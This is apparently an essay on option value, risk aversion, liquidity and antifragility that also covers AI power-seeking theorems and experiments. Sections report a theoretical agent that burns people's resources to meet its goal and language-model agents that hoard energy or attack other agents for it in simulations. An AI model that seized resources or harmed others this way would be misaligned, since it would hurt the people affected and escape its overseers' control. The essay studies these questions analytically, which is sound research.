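For a holder who can't hedge, volatility makes the right to refuse more valuable but also makes the payoff riskier. The added risk matters more when she is very likely to use the option. Suppose she has the right to buy something next year for 70, and it is worth 100 today. If its value is certain to stay at 100, the right is worth 30 to her. If its value may rise or fall by 10, the right is worth 27.6, and if by 20, it is worth 21.3. She would buy in all these cases, so the right to refuse doesn't help her and the wider spread only adds risk. A swing of 30 lowers the value of the right to 12.9, but larger swings raise it slightly because she can refuse to buy after a fall.

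Her aversion to risk also affects when she should act. Suppose she can put up a building for 90, either now or next year. It would be worth 100 today and will be worth 120 or 80 next year, with equal probability. Her choices are:

| What she does | Gain if the value rises | Gain if it falls | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds now and sells at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waits a year, then decides | 30 | 0 | 9.8 |
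| Builds now and keeps the building for a year | 30 | −10 | 1.3 |

With a hedge, waiting would be worth 15 and she would wait. Without one, she should build at once if she can sell the building, because selling ends her risk. If she has to keep it, she should wait, because building now would expose her to a loss she could otherwise avoid.

Henderson (2007), in *Valuing the option to invest in an incomplete market*, studied the case in which investing ends the risk. An entrepreneur can pay a cost $K$ at any time for a single payment $V$. The opportunity never expires, the cost rises at the interest rate, and $V$ changes by random percentages with volatility $\sigma$. She has exponential utility over her wealth and can trade an asset whose correlation with $V$ is $\rho$. She should invest once $V$ reaches the threshold $V^*$ that solves

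$$V^* - K = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(1 + \frac{aV^*}{\beta}\right), \qquad a = \gamma(1-\rho^2)$$

The hedge thus works like a reduction in her risk aversion from $\gamma$ to $a$. As $a$ approaches zero, the threshold approaches $\beta K/(\beta-1)$, as in McDonald and Siegel's model. If no traded asset moves with the project, and its value grows on average by $g$ a year more than the cost, $\beta$ is $1 - 2g/\sigma^2$. For a project that is worth exactly its cost of 1 today, and an entrepreneur with $a = 1$, the formulas give:

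| Growth of value compared with cost | Volatility | Threshold if she ignores unhedgeable risk | Her threshold | Value of the option to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year slower | 20% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| 4% a year slower | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| 1% a year faster | 20% | never invests | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| 1% a year faster | 40% | never invests | 2.3 | 0.43 |

When the project's value grows more slowly than its cost, higher volatility, as usual, makes the option worth more and leads its holder to wait for a higher project value before investing. When the value grows faster than the cost, a risk-neutral investor would wait forever. The risk-averse entrepreneur eventually invests, and higher volatility lowers both the project value at which she invests and the value of her option.

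A few enormous gains raise the project's average value. At a growth advantage of 1% and a volatility of 20%, the project's median value falls by 1% a year relative to its cost, even though the mean rises. At 40% volatility, the median falls by 7% a year. Exponential utility gives little extra weight to an enormous gain, so the entrepreneur won't wait for one.

In Henderson's model, this reversal occurs with any risk aversion, provided that the growth advantage, adjusted for market risk, is positive but less than half of $\sigma^2$. Her example is a small biotechnology firm that plans to sell a drug technology to a larger company. Using the returns on two stock indexes as rough stand-ins, she finds that the owner should sell at some finite price, although an owner indifferent to unhedgeable risk would never sell.

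Mistiming an investment can be expensive even where volatility has its usual effect. In another of her examples, the entrepreneur should invest when the project is worth 1.29 times its cost. Waiting until it is worth 1.5 times its cost, the right threshold for someone with a perfect hedge, loses about 20% of the option's value.

Grasselli studied a version of this model in which the opportunity expires after ten years. In his examples, the threshold still rises with volatility. This is consistent with Henderson's result because Grasselli sets the project's annual growth rate 4 percentage points below the market's required return.

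### A single payment or a stream of income

*Investment, Consumption, and Hedging under Incomplete Markets* (Miao and Wang, 2007) compares a developer who sells a building on completion with one who keeps it and collects the rent. With complete markets, the two would build at the same time, because anyone could sell the right to the rent at its market price. In the model, the developer has exponential utility over what he consumes each year, and he can save, borrow and, in some versions, trade a market portfolio. The project's value or income changes by random amounts rather than random percentages.

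For a single payment with no hedge, and for small volatility, the threshold is approximately

$$I + \frac{\alpha}{r} + \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - \gamma\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $I$ is the cost, $r$ the interest rate, $\alpha$ the average yearly rise in the payment and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its yearly change. More volatility delays investment if $\gamma$ is below $1/\alpha$ and brings it forward if $\gamma$ is above. If the payment rises by 5 a year on average, the dividing line is a risk aversion of 0.2. Henderson's condition depends on the project's growth and volatility instead, which an observer can estimate more easily than a developer's risk aversion.

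A developer who keeps the building still has the risk after he builds. If the yearly income is $y$ when he starts, the whole stream is worth

$$\frac{y}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^2} - \frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2r^2}$$

to him, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ now describe the yearly change in income. The last term is his discount for risk. Risk aversion therefore lowers the value of the finished building as well as the value of waiting, and to a first approximation the two effects on timing cancel out. In a closer approximation, the finished building loses slightly more, so a more risk-averse developer builds later. This is the opposite of what happens when he can sell.

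Henderson and Hobson (2005), in *A Note on Irreversible Investment, Hedging and Optimal Consumption Problems*, confirmed this without approximations. For an income stream, the threshold rises with the risk aversion that remains after hedging. It also rises with volatility, unless volatility's effect on the project's market risk offsets this. That can happen when the income moves in the opposite direction to an asset that earns more than the interest rate, because the income then works as insurance.

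The effect of an agent's risk aversion therefore depends on whether committing ends its exposure to risk or begins it. A graduate who could sell her future earnings on the day she chose medicine would be like the developer who sells, because committing would end her exposure. In practice she has to live with the career, so her aversion to risk is a reason to learn more before choosing.

### Goals without a common unit

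These holders all want money, so each can state an option's worth as an amount of money. An agent with another goal can use a probability instead. The graduate might say she would exchange her present position for a 70% chance of her favourite future and a 30% chance of her worst. This measure works for one agent with one goal, and it already accounts for her attitude to risk.

It doesn't provide a way to average over different goals. Doubling every number in an agent's utility function changes none of its choices, so the size of the numbers is a convention. Suppose an agent may have either of two goals, with equal probability, and the best attainable results from two positions are:

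| Position | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Average | Average if goal 2's numbers are tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Position A has the higher average on the original scale and position B on the new one, although the change of scale wouldn't affect how an agent with either goal behaves. Setting each goal's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1 would determine which position ranks higher, but so would other rules, and they can give different answers. In POWER, the modeller determines the ranking by choosing the distribution of rewards. An option on the best of two shares doesn't have this problem, since both shares pay in money.

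Some sets of choices can be compared without measuring their value on a scale. For an agent acting alone, whatever its goal, adding choices to a set never makes the set worth less, provided that having the extra choices requires no sacrifice and the agent will still choose by that goal.

### Ranking positions by power

On this basis, Tarsney ranks each pair of positions by which one an agent with a random goal would be more likely to choose. He never adds one goal's utility to another's, so the relative scale of their utilities doesn't matter. He assumes that the random selection of goals favours no outcome, that every utility function is possible, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

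Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that two positions offer, and defines four ways in which position A can give more power than position B:

| Relation | What A offers | Choice of a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All of B's lotteries and others besides | More likely A than B |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries, with room to shift the odds in every direction from each | A, with probability 1 |
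| Permuted inclusion | A copy of B's set with the outcomes relabelled, and other lotteries besides | At least as likely A as B |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's set, with room to shift the odds in every direction | More likely A than B |

If interiority holds, every agent with a preference among the outcomes has a reason to choose A. Suppose B gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance, while A lets the agent raise any one of them to 40%, with the other two falling to 30%. The agent does better with A whichever outcome it likes best. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may sometimes improve an agent's position in this way, though he admits that this is an idealisation.

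Relabelling lets the ranking cover positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the prediction. In Tarsney's example, one action leads to outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other leads to a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the first lottery and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second. Swapping the labels X and Y turns the first action's lottery into the first of these, so the second action offers a relabelled copy plus an extra choice. A random agent is still equally likely to take either action, because it takes the first if it prefers X to Y and the second if it prefers Y to X. The extra lottery improves the second action only for agents that would have taken it anyway.

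### Why the ranking has gaps

Many pairs of positions stand in none of these relations, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair could work for all the distributions of goals he allows. His proof compares a power to avoid something with a power to promote something. With four possible outcomes, suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The best expected utilities for two kinds of agent are:

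| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose to rule out an outcome if nearly all possible goals are of the easy kind, and to promote one if nearly all are of the hard kind. Neither assumption favours any particular outcome, so an observer who knows nothing else about the agent's goal can't say which position it is more likely to choose.

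A numerical measure doesn't avoid this. Tarsney considers taking the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then averaging over all the sets. The two positions in the table both score exactly 0.65 on this measure. They both score 0.6 if the modeller instead averages the best expected utility over goals whose four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Even when two positions tie on average, nearly every agent in some group could prefer the same one.

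The power to rule out the worst outcome resembles a put option, which protects its owner against a fall, and the power to promote the best outcome resembles a call. Traders can rank a put and a call by price because both pay out in money. The agent's two powers have no common unit, so comparing them requires knowing what kind of goal the agent has.

### The exception for near-absolute power

The gaps matter less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery available from any other position, so no agent could do better from another position, and most would do worse. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities, near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

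Suppose an agent could give any one of the four outcomes a 97% probability and leave the others at 1% each. The hard-to-please agent would get 0.97, far more than from either position in the table. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, better than promoting one outcome under the weaker power but slightly worse than ruling one out for certain.

The agents also differ in how much risk they would take to get this power. Suppose each can now raise an outcome's probability only to 1/2, and can gamble on gaining near-absolute power at the risk of getting an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent should accept a risk of failure of up to about 48%, and the easy-to-please one up to about 16%. An agent that could already rule out its one bad outcome should accept no risk. Tarsney therefore makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power is very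 costly.

He also leaves aside agents that dislike seeking power in itself. A strong enough dislike could stop an agent from choosing even a position better in every direction, so no choice would be certain any more. He suspects that the weaker claims, about which choice is more likely, would still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. Like the theorems, this argument depends on the observer's ignorance, so it no longer applies once people know something about how training has shaped the agent.

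Whether the exception applies to future AI systems depends on the world they enter. If one system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, Tarsney expects that power to be tempting under most goals the system might have. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other options, such as a quiet private life. He concludes that in such a world, the general usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what an AI system will do.

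## Holding money and other general-purpose resources

Few advantages help with every possible goal, but having more money seems to come close. Money doesn't commit its owner to any one use, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has a reason to hold some. But holding money usually means giving up a return, and economists have long asked why people do it.

### Why people hold money

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes gave three motives for holding money rather than bonds that pay interest. People need it for everyday purchases between one payday and the next (the transactions motive). They want some in reserve for sudden expenses and unexpected bargains (the precautionary motive). They may also expect bond prices to fall and prefer to buy later (the speculative motive). Keynes called the resulting demand for money "liquidity preference".

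The last two motives both involve acting after learning something. John Hicks made this central to his account of liquidity in *The Crisis in Keynesian Economics* (1974). He argued that liquidity matters only in a sequence of choices, because someone who buys an asset that is hard to resell has fewer ways to respond to what she learns later.

Jones and Ostroy (1984) formalized this in *Flexibility and Uncertainty* and applied the result to both liquid assets and the delay of irreversible investment. In their model, an agent takes a position, receives news, and can then move to another position at a cost. One position is more flexible than another if, for any amount the agent is willing to spend on moving, the agent can reach everything from it that it could have reached from the other, and possibly more. They showed that the more an agent expects its beliefs to change, the more flexible a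 position it takes.

Suppose an agent has 100 in money and will need one of two machines next year, with even odds on which. Either machine costs 100, now or later. The right one will be worth 120 to the agent and the wrong one 80. A machine bought today also earns 6 during the year, but the agent can't resell it. On average, the two positions are worth:

| What the agent will learn before next year | Buy a machine today | Hold money |
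|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 106 | 100 |
| A forecast that is right 75% of the time | 106 | 110 |
| Which machine it needs | 106 | 120 |

The agent gives up 6 by staying flexible, and it should do so if the forecast is right more than 65% of the time.

To see why better news always favours money here, let $p$ be the agent's probability, after the news, that it needs machine A. With money in hand it buys whichever machine looks better, so its position is worth the larger of $80+40p$ and $120-40p$. If it has already bought machine A, its position is worth $86+40p$. The advantage of money is the difference:

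$$D(p) = \max(-6,\; 34 - 80p)$$

This function slopes down and then goes flat, so it is convex in beliefs. Better information therefore never lowers its average, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The 75% forecast moves $p$ to 0.25 or 0.75, where $D$ is 14 or −6, and these average to the advantage of 4 in the table.

The argument works because the agent has nothing left to decide after buying the machine, so the machine's value is linear in $p$. If the less flexible position also allows some later choice, its value is convex too, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. In Whitmeyer's doctor example, an extra treatment could make a test less useful for this reason. The rule therefore needs further conditions when an agent compares two partly flexible positions.

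### Saving more and staying flexible

The agent with the machines cares only about its average result, so dislike of risk is not its reason for holding money. Precautionary saving, as economists now use the term, is a different motive. It affects how much an agent saves, whereas the desire for flexibility affects the form its savings take.

Suppose the graduate earns 100 this year and expects 100 next year, there is no interest, and spending $c$ in a year gives her utility $\ln c$. She saves nothing, because her spending is already even. Now suppose next year's income will be 150 or 50, with equal probability. She should save the amount $s$ at which one more unit of spending is worth as much to her this year as it will be, on average, next year:

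$$u'(100-s) = E[u'(Y+s)]$$

Here $Y$ is next year's income and $u'$ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of spending. For her, $u'(c)$ is $1/c$, and the solution is about 11. An extra unit would be worth much more to her in the bad year and only a little less in the good year, so the risk makes saving more attractive.

Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that this effect depends on the curvature of marginal utility, and that risk aversion alone is not enough. If her marginal utility fell in a straight line, she would still dislike the risk, but the effects of good and bad years would cancel out and she would save nothing. Miles Kimball (1990) named the relevant quantity prudence and measured it by $-u'''/u''$, just as economists measure risk aversion by $-u''/u'$. The two are equal under exponential utility, which is why a single number could represent both in Miao and Wang's model. They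 attribute the cases in which volatility speeds up investment to a strong precautionary motive.

The graduate in this example doesn't need flexibility. If she knew she would spend her savings on food, she could buy 11 worth of tinned food today and be just as well off. The agent with the machines is the opposite case. Its marginal utility is constant, so risk to its income wouldn't make it save more, but it keeps all its wealth in money when it expects a good forecast.

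Real savers usually have both motives. Bayer, Lütticke and colleagues (2015) model households that can hold either liquid assets or physical investments that are hard to sell. When income becomes riskier, the households spend less and also move their savings into liquid assets. Total demand and output then fall, unless a central bank supplies the extra liquidity. Holding money can therefore be sensible for each household even when it lowers output for all of them.

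### Companies' cash

Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz (2009) found that the average American industrial company held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006. By 2006, the average company could have repaid all its debts from its cash. Bates and his co-authors attribute the rise mainly to riskier cash flows, smaller inventories, fewer unpaid customer bills and more spending on research. They found no consistent evidence for another common explanation, that managers pile up cash against the interests of shareholders.

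A company needs a cash reserve because raising money from outsiders is expensive, especially when it is already short. Raising money for research is even more expensive, because a lender can't easily seize and sell a half-finished research programme. The reserve protects the later investment opportunities that Myers described, which are worth little to a company that can't pay for them. The motive for holding it is called precautionary, although a company has no marginal utility of its own.

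In Glenn Boyle and Graeme Guthrie's (2003) model, the option to delay is worth less to a firm that may run short of funds later, so the firm invests sooner than it would if finance were always available. In the widget factory example, building now gains \$300, and waiting a year gains \$386 on average. But if there is more than about a 22% chance that the firm won't have the \$800 next year, waiting is worth less than \$300 and the firm should build now. In Boyle and Guthrie's model, more uncertainty can therefore either delay investment or speed it up.

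A call option to buy at 100 is useless to a holder who has no money and can neither borrow nor sell the option. Similarly, an agent that keeps many futures open needs the means to pursue one of them. This gives it a reason to acquire resources as well as to avoid committing the ones it has.

### A theorem about taking resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that knows exactly what every action will do, in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources in a region determine which actions are possible there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent maximises the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

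Their main question is what happens to a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in the region that produces new resources and has no lasting cost. The agent may have to put in resources at first, as with solar panels that take energy to build and later repay it. They prove three results:

- If a cheap lunch uses only resources that some best plan can spare, at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
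- If the resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes some.
- The same is true even if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the region's state could matter to it.

They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent wants 1s. It can burn a cell to get one unit of energy, which ruins that cell for good, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are four 0s in the region the agent cares about and four 1s in a region where people live. The agent can leave the people's region alone, burn two of its own cells and turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the people's four cells instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s. It leaves the people alone only if a 1 in their region is worth at least half as much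 to it as a 1 in its own.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The results depend mostly on the model's assumptions, including that extra resources never do harm and that nobody responds to the agent's taking them except in ways already built into how a region behaves. They use the model to answer the claim that powerful AI systems would prefer to trade, since its agent trades only if trading brings in more than force or any other method. They acknowledge that real systems can't compute perfect plans and that their agent stands outside the world it acts on. Tarsney adds that results tied to such a specific environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

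The theorem also leaves out the reasons for holding money. Its agent has nothing to learn and faces no risk, so it never needs a reserve. It takes resources to spend them, and anything left over at the end has no value in itself. If only one 0 remained in its own region and a million cells remained in the people's, it would need to burn only one of those cells. It could still burn the rest, since it would lose nothing by doing so, but it would have no reason to. Adding uncertainty would give it one, because it might later discover a use for the energy.

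### What would replace money

The energy in the Bit Universe works whether or not anyone else values it. Money is flexible only because other people accept it in exchange for nearly everything else. An agent that nobody will sell to can't reach anything with it, and by Jones and Ostroy's definition its money is then a very inflexible position. An AI system might hold other general-purpose resources, but each has limits of its own:

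| Resource | What it can be used for | What is lost by holding it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything that others will sell to the agent | Returns on other assets, and value through inflation |
| Computing power | Any program that fits on the hardware | Every unused hour, and value as the hardware ages |
| Stored energy | Any machine the agent controls | Some energy in storage |
| Access to accounts and systems | Whatever those systems can do | Little, while the access lasts |

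None of these replaces money completely. Computing power helps an agent find a proof or write software, and energy helps it heat a building, but exchanging one for the other usually requires a trading partner. Neither is more flexible than the other in Jones and Ostroy's sense, because each makes some things easy to achieve that the other doesn't. Which one an agent should hold depends on its goal and on what it can do without other people's cooperation. The claim that agents with different goals will want "resources" may therefore be true even if they want different ones. They have more reason to want the same resource when a working market lets them exchange it for others.

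### Where hoarding stops

An agent can have reason to hold some of a resource without having reason to hold as much as possible. Suppose it may need any amount from 0 to 100 units next year, with all amounts equally likely. It loses 0.1 for each unit it holds and 1 for each unit it needs but lacks. The next unit is worth holding only if the chance of needing it is above 10%, so the agent should hold 90. If it loses 0.3 for each unit it holds, it should hold 70. Even with no loss from holding, it gains nothing from having more than 100.

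Christopher Carroll's buffer-stock model of households (1997) has a similar stopping point. The households are impatient, but they fear a loss of income. Their caution outweighs their impatience until their wealth reaches a target level relative to their income, so they save when they are below the target and spend when they are above it.

A goal that can be fully achieved also limits what an agent needs, but not firmly. Suppose an agent needs just one working machine, and each machine has an independent 10% chance of failing. A second machine raises its chance of success from 90% to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. Each further spare still helps, but the gain soon becomes so tiny that even a small cost of holding machines will stop the agent from adding more. If spares are free, the goal itself gives the agent no reason to stop.

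Unless an agent wants resources for their own sake, it has to use them at some point. If unspent resources grow faster than the agent discounts the future, it can be like an investor who loses nothing by waiting and never invests. Such an agent could keep accumulating resources for a very long time even though its goal requires it to spend them.

### Do AI agents hoard?

Researchers have begun to put language models into simulated economies where this behaviour could appear. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave each of five small models a stock of energy that fell with every word it generated, and fell faster for larger models. In each of 30 rounds, a model could answer exam questions to earn energy, give energy away or do nothing. A model that ran out stopped until another donated to it. The researchers prompted the models to stay active and, depending on the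 condition, to maximise either their own energy or the group's.

No model donated in any of the five runs with the selfish goal. The three smallest models stayed active, and each earned more energy than it spent. With the group goal, one of these three used 29% of its actions to donate, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out. When the researchers removed the extra charge for size, no model ran out and none donated under either goal. That makes sense even for the group goal, since moving energy between active models doesn't increase the total.

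The same models therefore kept their energy or gave it away depending mainly on one instruction. The experiment provides little evidence about instrumental convergence, because the prompt made energy the goal and models that accumulated it were following instructions.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a less direct prompt in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* The prompt explained that agents without energy die, but didn't tell them to survive or to gather anything. The agents moved around a grid where each food source gave 50 units of energy, each step used 2, and reproducing used 150. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced as soon as they had about 150 units, while a minority first built up much larger reserves. In a later test with a limit on the population, agents running GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once energy was plentiful and they could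 no longer reproduce, but those running GPT-4o kept exploring.

Researchers should record what agents do as well as what they write. In one published response, for example, an agent had 343 units and several food sources within two or three steps. It chose to stay where it was, but wrote in its memory notes that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation".

Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. The same sentence reduced attacks by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50% to zero but left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked more when it wasn't told that this was a game.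 The result fits at least as well with a model that plays whatever part the prompt suggests. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, too few to measure such differences well.

A model can also apply the precautionary motive when its task is to manage cash. In *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked ChatGPT's reasoning model to manage a bank's cash during a simulated day of payments, with sudden shortages and competing priorities. Without special training, it closely followed the standard practice of keeping a precautionary buffer while limiting delays. This doesn't show that a model would build up a reserve while doing some other task. Researchers also can't assume that simulated savers resemble human ones. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), language-model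 agents are less averse to losses than people and discount future rewards more heavily.

None of these experiments separates the possible motives. A better test would give an agent a goal unrelated to its resources and let it choose between general credit and cheaper supplies that have only one use. If it held more credit when it expected useful news, that would suggest it wanted flexibility. If it set aside more in total when its income was riskier, that would point to precaution. If it accumulated just as much in every condition, that would be a habit neither theory explains. The setting also matters, because some simulated economies let money appear or vanish. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a town of 100 language-model agents in which every transaction conserves money. There, whatever one agent hoards is unavailable to the others, so researchers could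 measure both the hoard and its effect on everyone else.

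## Whether agents with many options gain from disorder

An agent with reserves and several futures still open to it can adapt when something unexpected happens. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on uncertainty and former option trader, makes the stronger claim that such an agent does better because unexpected things happen. He calls such an agent "antifragile", in contrast to something fragile, such as a glass, which shocks can only harm, and something robust, such as a rock, which they barely affect.

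### Keeping only the good results

Taleb (2012) argues in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* that trial and error works because of the shape of its payoffs, and that luck alone could not explain lasting progress. His example is a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it improves the dish. Suppose each new spice is equally likely to make the dish better or worse by 10. On average, a cook who had to keep every change would gain nothing, but one who can discard the failures gains 5. If stronger spices change the dish by 20 either way, she gains 10.

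Taleb calls her advantage the convexity bias. It is the difference in expected payoff between choosing late and choosing early, in this case for a call option with a strike price of zero.

Taleb draws practical rules from this, such as making each trial cheap, running as many as possible, and revising plans often. He says that five one-year options in a row are vastly more valuable than a single five-year option. For a share at 100 with a volatility of 20%, no interest, and each strike set at the share price when the option starts, the Black–Scholes formula values the five at 39.8 in total and the single option at 17.7. So he is right about the value, but a seller would also charge more than twice as much for the five.

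An agent can therefore benefit from more disorder without making a profit. If each trial costs the cook 6, she loses 1 on average with the mild spices and gains 4 with the strong ones. Stronger spices improve her average result by 5, but if she has only mild ones, she should stop experimenting.

### What the definition requires

In a letter to the journal *Nature*, Taleb, in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, defines fragility as a sensitivity to harm that accelerates as the stress grows, which gives a concave curve. An antifragile response is convex. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, make this precise for a payoff that depends on some uncertain variable. The payoff is antifragile over a given range of good outcomes if it meets two conditions:

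- On the bad side, a wider spread of the variable increases the expected losses by no more than a fixed bound.
- Within the good range, the payoff gains from a wider spread at least as strongly as the variable itself does, after an adjustment for scale.

A simpler check compares an uneven exposure with an even one. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, take the response $f$ at two points equally far from $x$ and subtract the response at $x$:

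$$\frac{f(x+\lambda)+f(x-\lambda)}{2} - f(x)$$

If higher values of $f$ are better, a positive result means that variation helps.

Taleb and Douady's example of a concave response is a government that expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would shrink to 75 billion, but at 10% it would grow to 550 billion. Now suppose the government could buy insurance that pays it 350 billion if unemployment reaches 10%. With 8% and 10% equally likely, a premium of 175 billion would equal the average payout. The budget balance in billions would then be:

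| Unemployment | No insurance | Free insurance | Insurance for 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −75 | −75 | −250 |
| 9% | −200 | −200 | −375 |
| 10% | −550 | −200 | −375 |
| Average of 8% and 10% | −312.5 | −137.5 | −312.5 |
| That average minus the balance at 9% | −112.5 | +62.5 | +62.5 |

The insurance changes the government's balance from a concave function of unemployment to a convex one, which makes the government antifragile to unemployment. Its worst case is much better, but at the fair premium its average balance is the same as without insurance.

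Taleb and West stress that antifragility holds only for one variable and over a limited range. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) explains that if the response to a drug is convex, alternating between 140% and 60% of the usual dose works better than alternating between 120% and 80%. A large enough dose would still poison the patient. The graduate with a place at medical school and an offer from a law firm gains from uncertainty about which career will suit her better, but not from uncertainty about her health, which affects her prospects in both careers.

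Taleb and West are less careful about which kinds of disorder go together. They list volatility, incomplete knowledge, error, time and about a dozen others, and say that whatever gains from one gains from all. That makes sense for a fixed response to an uncertain variable, but an agent whose response depends on what it knows can gain from volatility and still lose from incomplete knowledge. For example, an agent that learns a gamble's outcome before deciding whether to take it gains when the possible outcomes are more spread out, but it is worse off if it has to rely on an unreliable forecast instead.

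### The barbell

Taleb's best-known practical advice is the "barbell", which combines very safe holdings with a small amount of very risky ones. Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, note that an investor with 80% of her money in cash can't lose more than 20%, however wrong her model of the market is. They also derive the barbell from a more general problem, in which they limit the probability and average size of losses beyond a threshold, fix the average return, and otherwise assume as little as possible about the returns. The resulting distribution has a tightly controlled part below the loss threshold and a widely spread part above it.

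To see where a barbell's gains come from, suppose an investor has 100 and can buy shares at 100 each, or calls with a strike of 100 for 10 each. The calls cost 10 because their sellers expect the share to rise or fall by 20. With even odds, she ends up with:

| Actual swing in the share | 80 in cash, 20 in calls | 80 in cash, 20 in shares | All in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 or 80 (average 90) | 102 or 98 (average 100) | 110 or 90 (average 100) |
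| 20 | 120 or 80 (average 100) | 104 or 96 (average 100) | 120 or 80 (average 100) |
| 40 | 160 or 80 (average 120) | 108 or 92 (average 100) | 140 or 60 (average 100) |

Holding cash limits an investor's loss, but her average return rises with the size of the share's swings only if she also holds calls. Even then, she comes out ahead only if the share moves more than the sellers of the calls expected. Taleb and Douady list a portfolio with 80% in cash as an example of robustness, which is a weaker claim than antifragility.

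A barbell also requires a stake that the agent can divide. The graduate can keep 80% of her savings in the bank and gamble with the rest, but if the gamble is a full-time career, she can't keep 80% of her working life safe. Similarly, an agent whose gamble could get it switched off can't risk only a small part of its survival.

### Whether buyers of convexity come out ahead

*Book Review*, a post about Taleb's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that his argument works only if people consistently underprice antifragility. In its example, oil costs \$10 and a one-year option to buy it at \$10 costs \$1. If the price can move by 20% either way, the buyer breaks even on average. If it can move by 1,000%, she has a bargain, but a seller who expected such swings would have charged more. The review likewise says that bankers may lose their jobs suddenly, but their high pay may already compensate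 them for that risk.

Peter Carr and Liuren Wu (2009) studied contracts that pay their buyer more when a share or index fluctuates more. They used the prices of listed options from 1996 to 2003 to calculate fair prices for these contracts on five American stock indexes and 35 individual stocks. On the main indexes, buyers would have paid considerably more on average than they received. Antti Ilmanen (2012) reviewed evidence from many markets and found that selling both financial insurance and lottery-like investments had paid off in the long run, while buying them had done poorly.

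Buyers may accept such losses because index options pay out in crashes, when money is worth most to them. The graduate might buy fire insurance for the same reason. Such a purchase can be reasonable even if it loses money on average, but the average loss is evidence against the claim that owning convexity makes people richer.

Taleb replied to Ilmanen in 2013, arguing among other things that a price history can't show that sellers overcharge for rare events if the events are missing from it. Suppose a put costs 1 a month and pays 120 in a crash, which has a 1% chance of happening each month. The buyer gains 0.2 a month on average, but there is a 30% chance that she will see no crash in ten years and lose every premium. A price history can also make a losing put look profitable. If the put pays only 80, the buyer loses 0.2 a month on average, yet about a third of ten-year histories would contain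 at least two crashes and show a profit.

Statistical work supports part of this reply. Mark Broadie, Mikhail Chernov and Michael Johannes (2009) simulated option returns and found that even the large historical losses on crash-protection puts could be due to chance in a market where options were correctly priced. Returns on combinations of options that don't depend on the market's direction gave more reliable evidence, and were consistent with buyers paying extra for protection against sudden jumps. Ian Dew-Becker and Stefano Giglio (2023) replicated options by trading the American stock market, using data from 1926 onwards, and did not find the heavy losses that buyers of listed options had suffered. This suggests that much of the cost came from buying from dealers, not from convexity itself.

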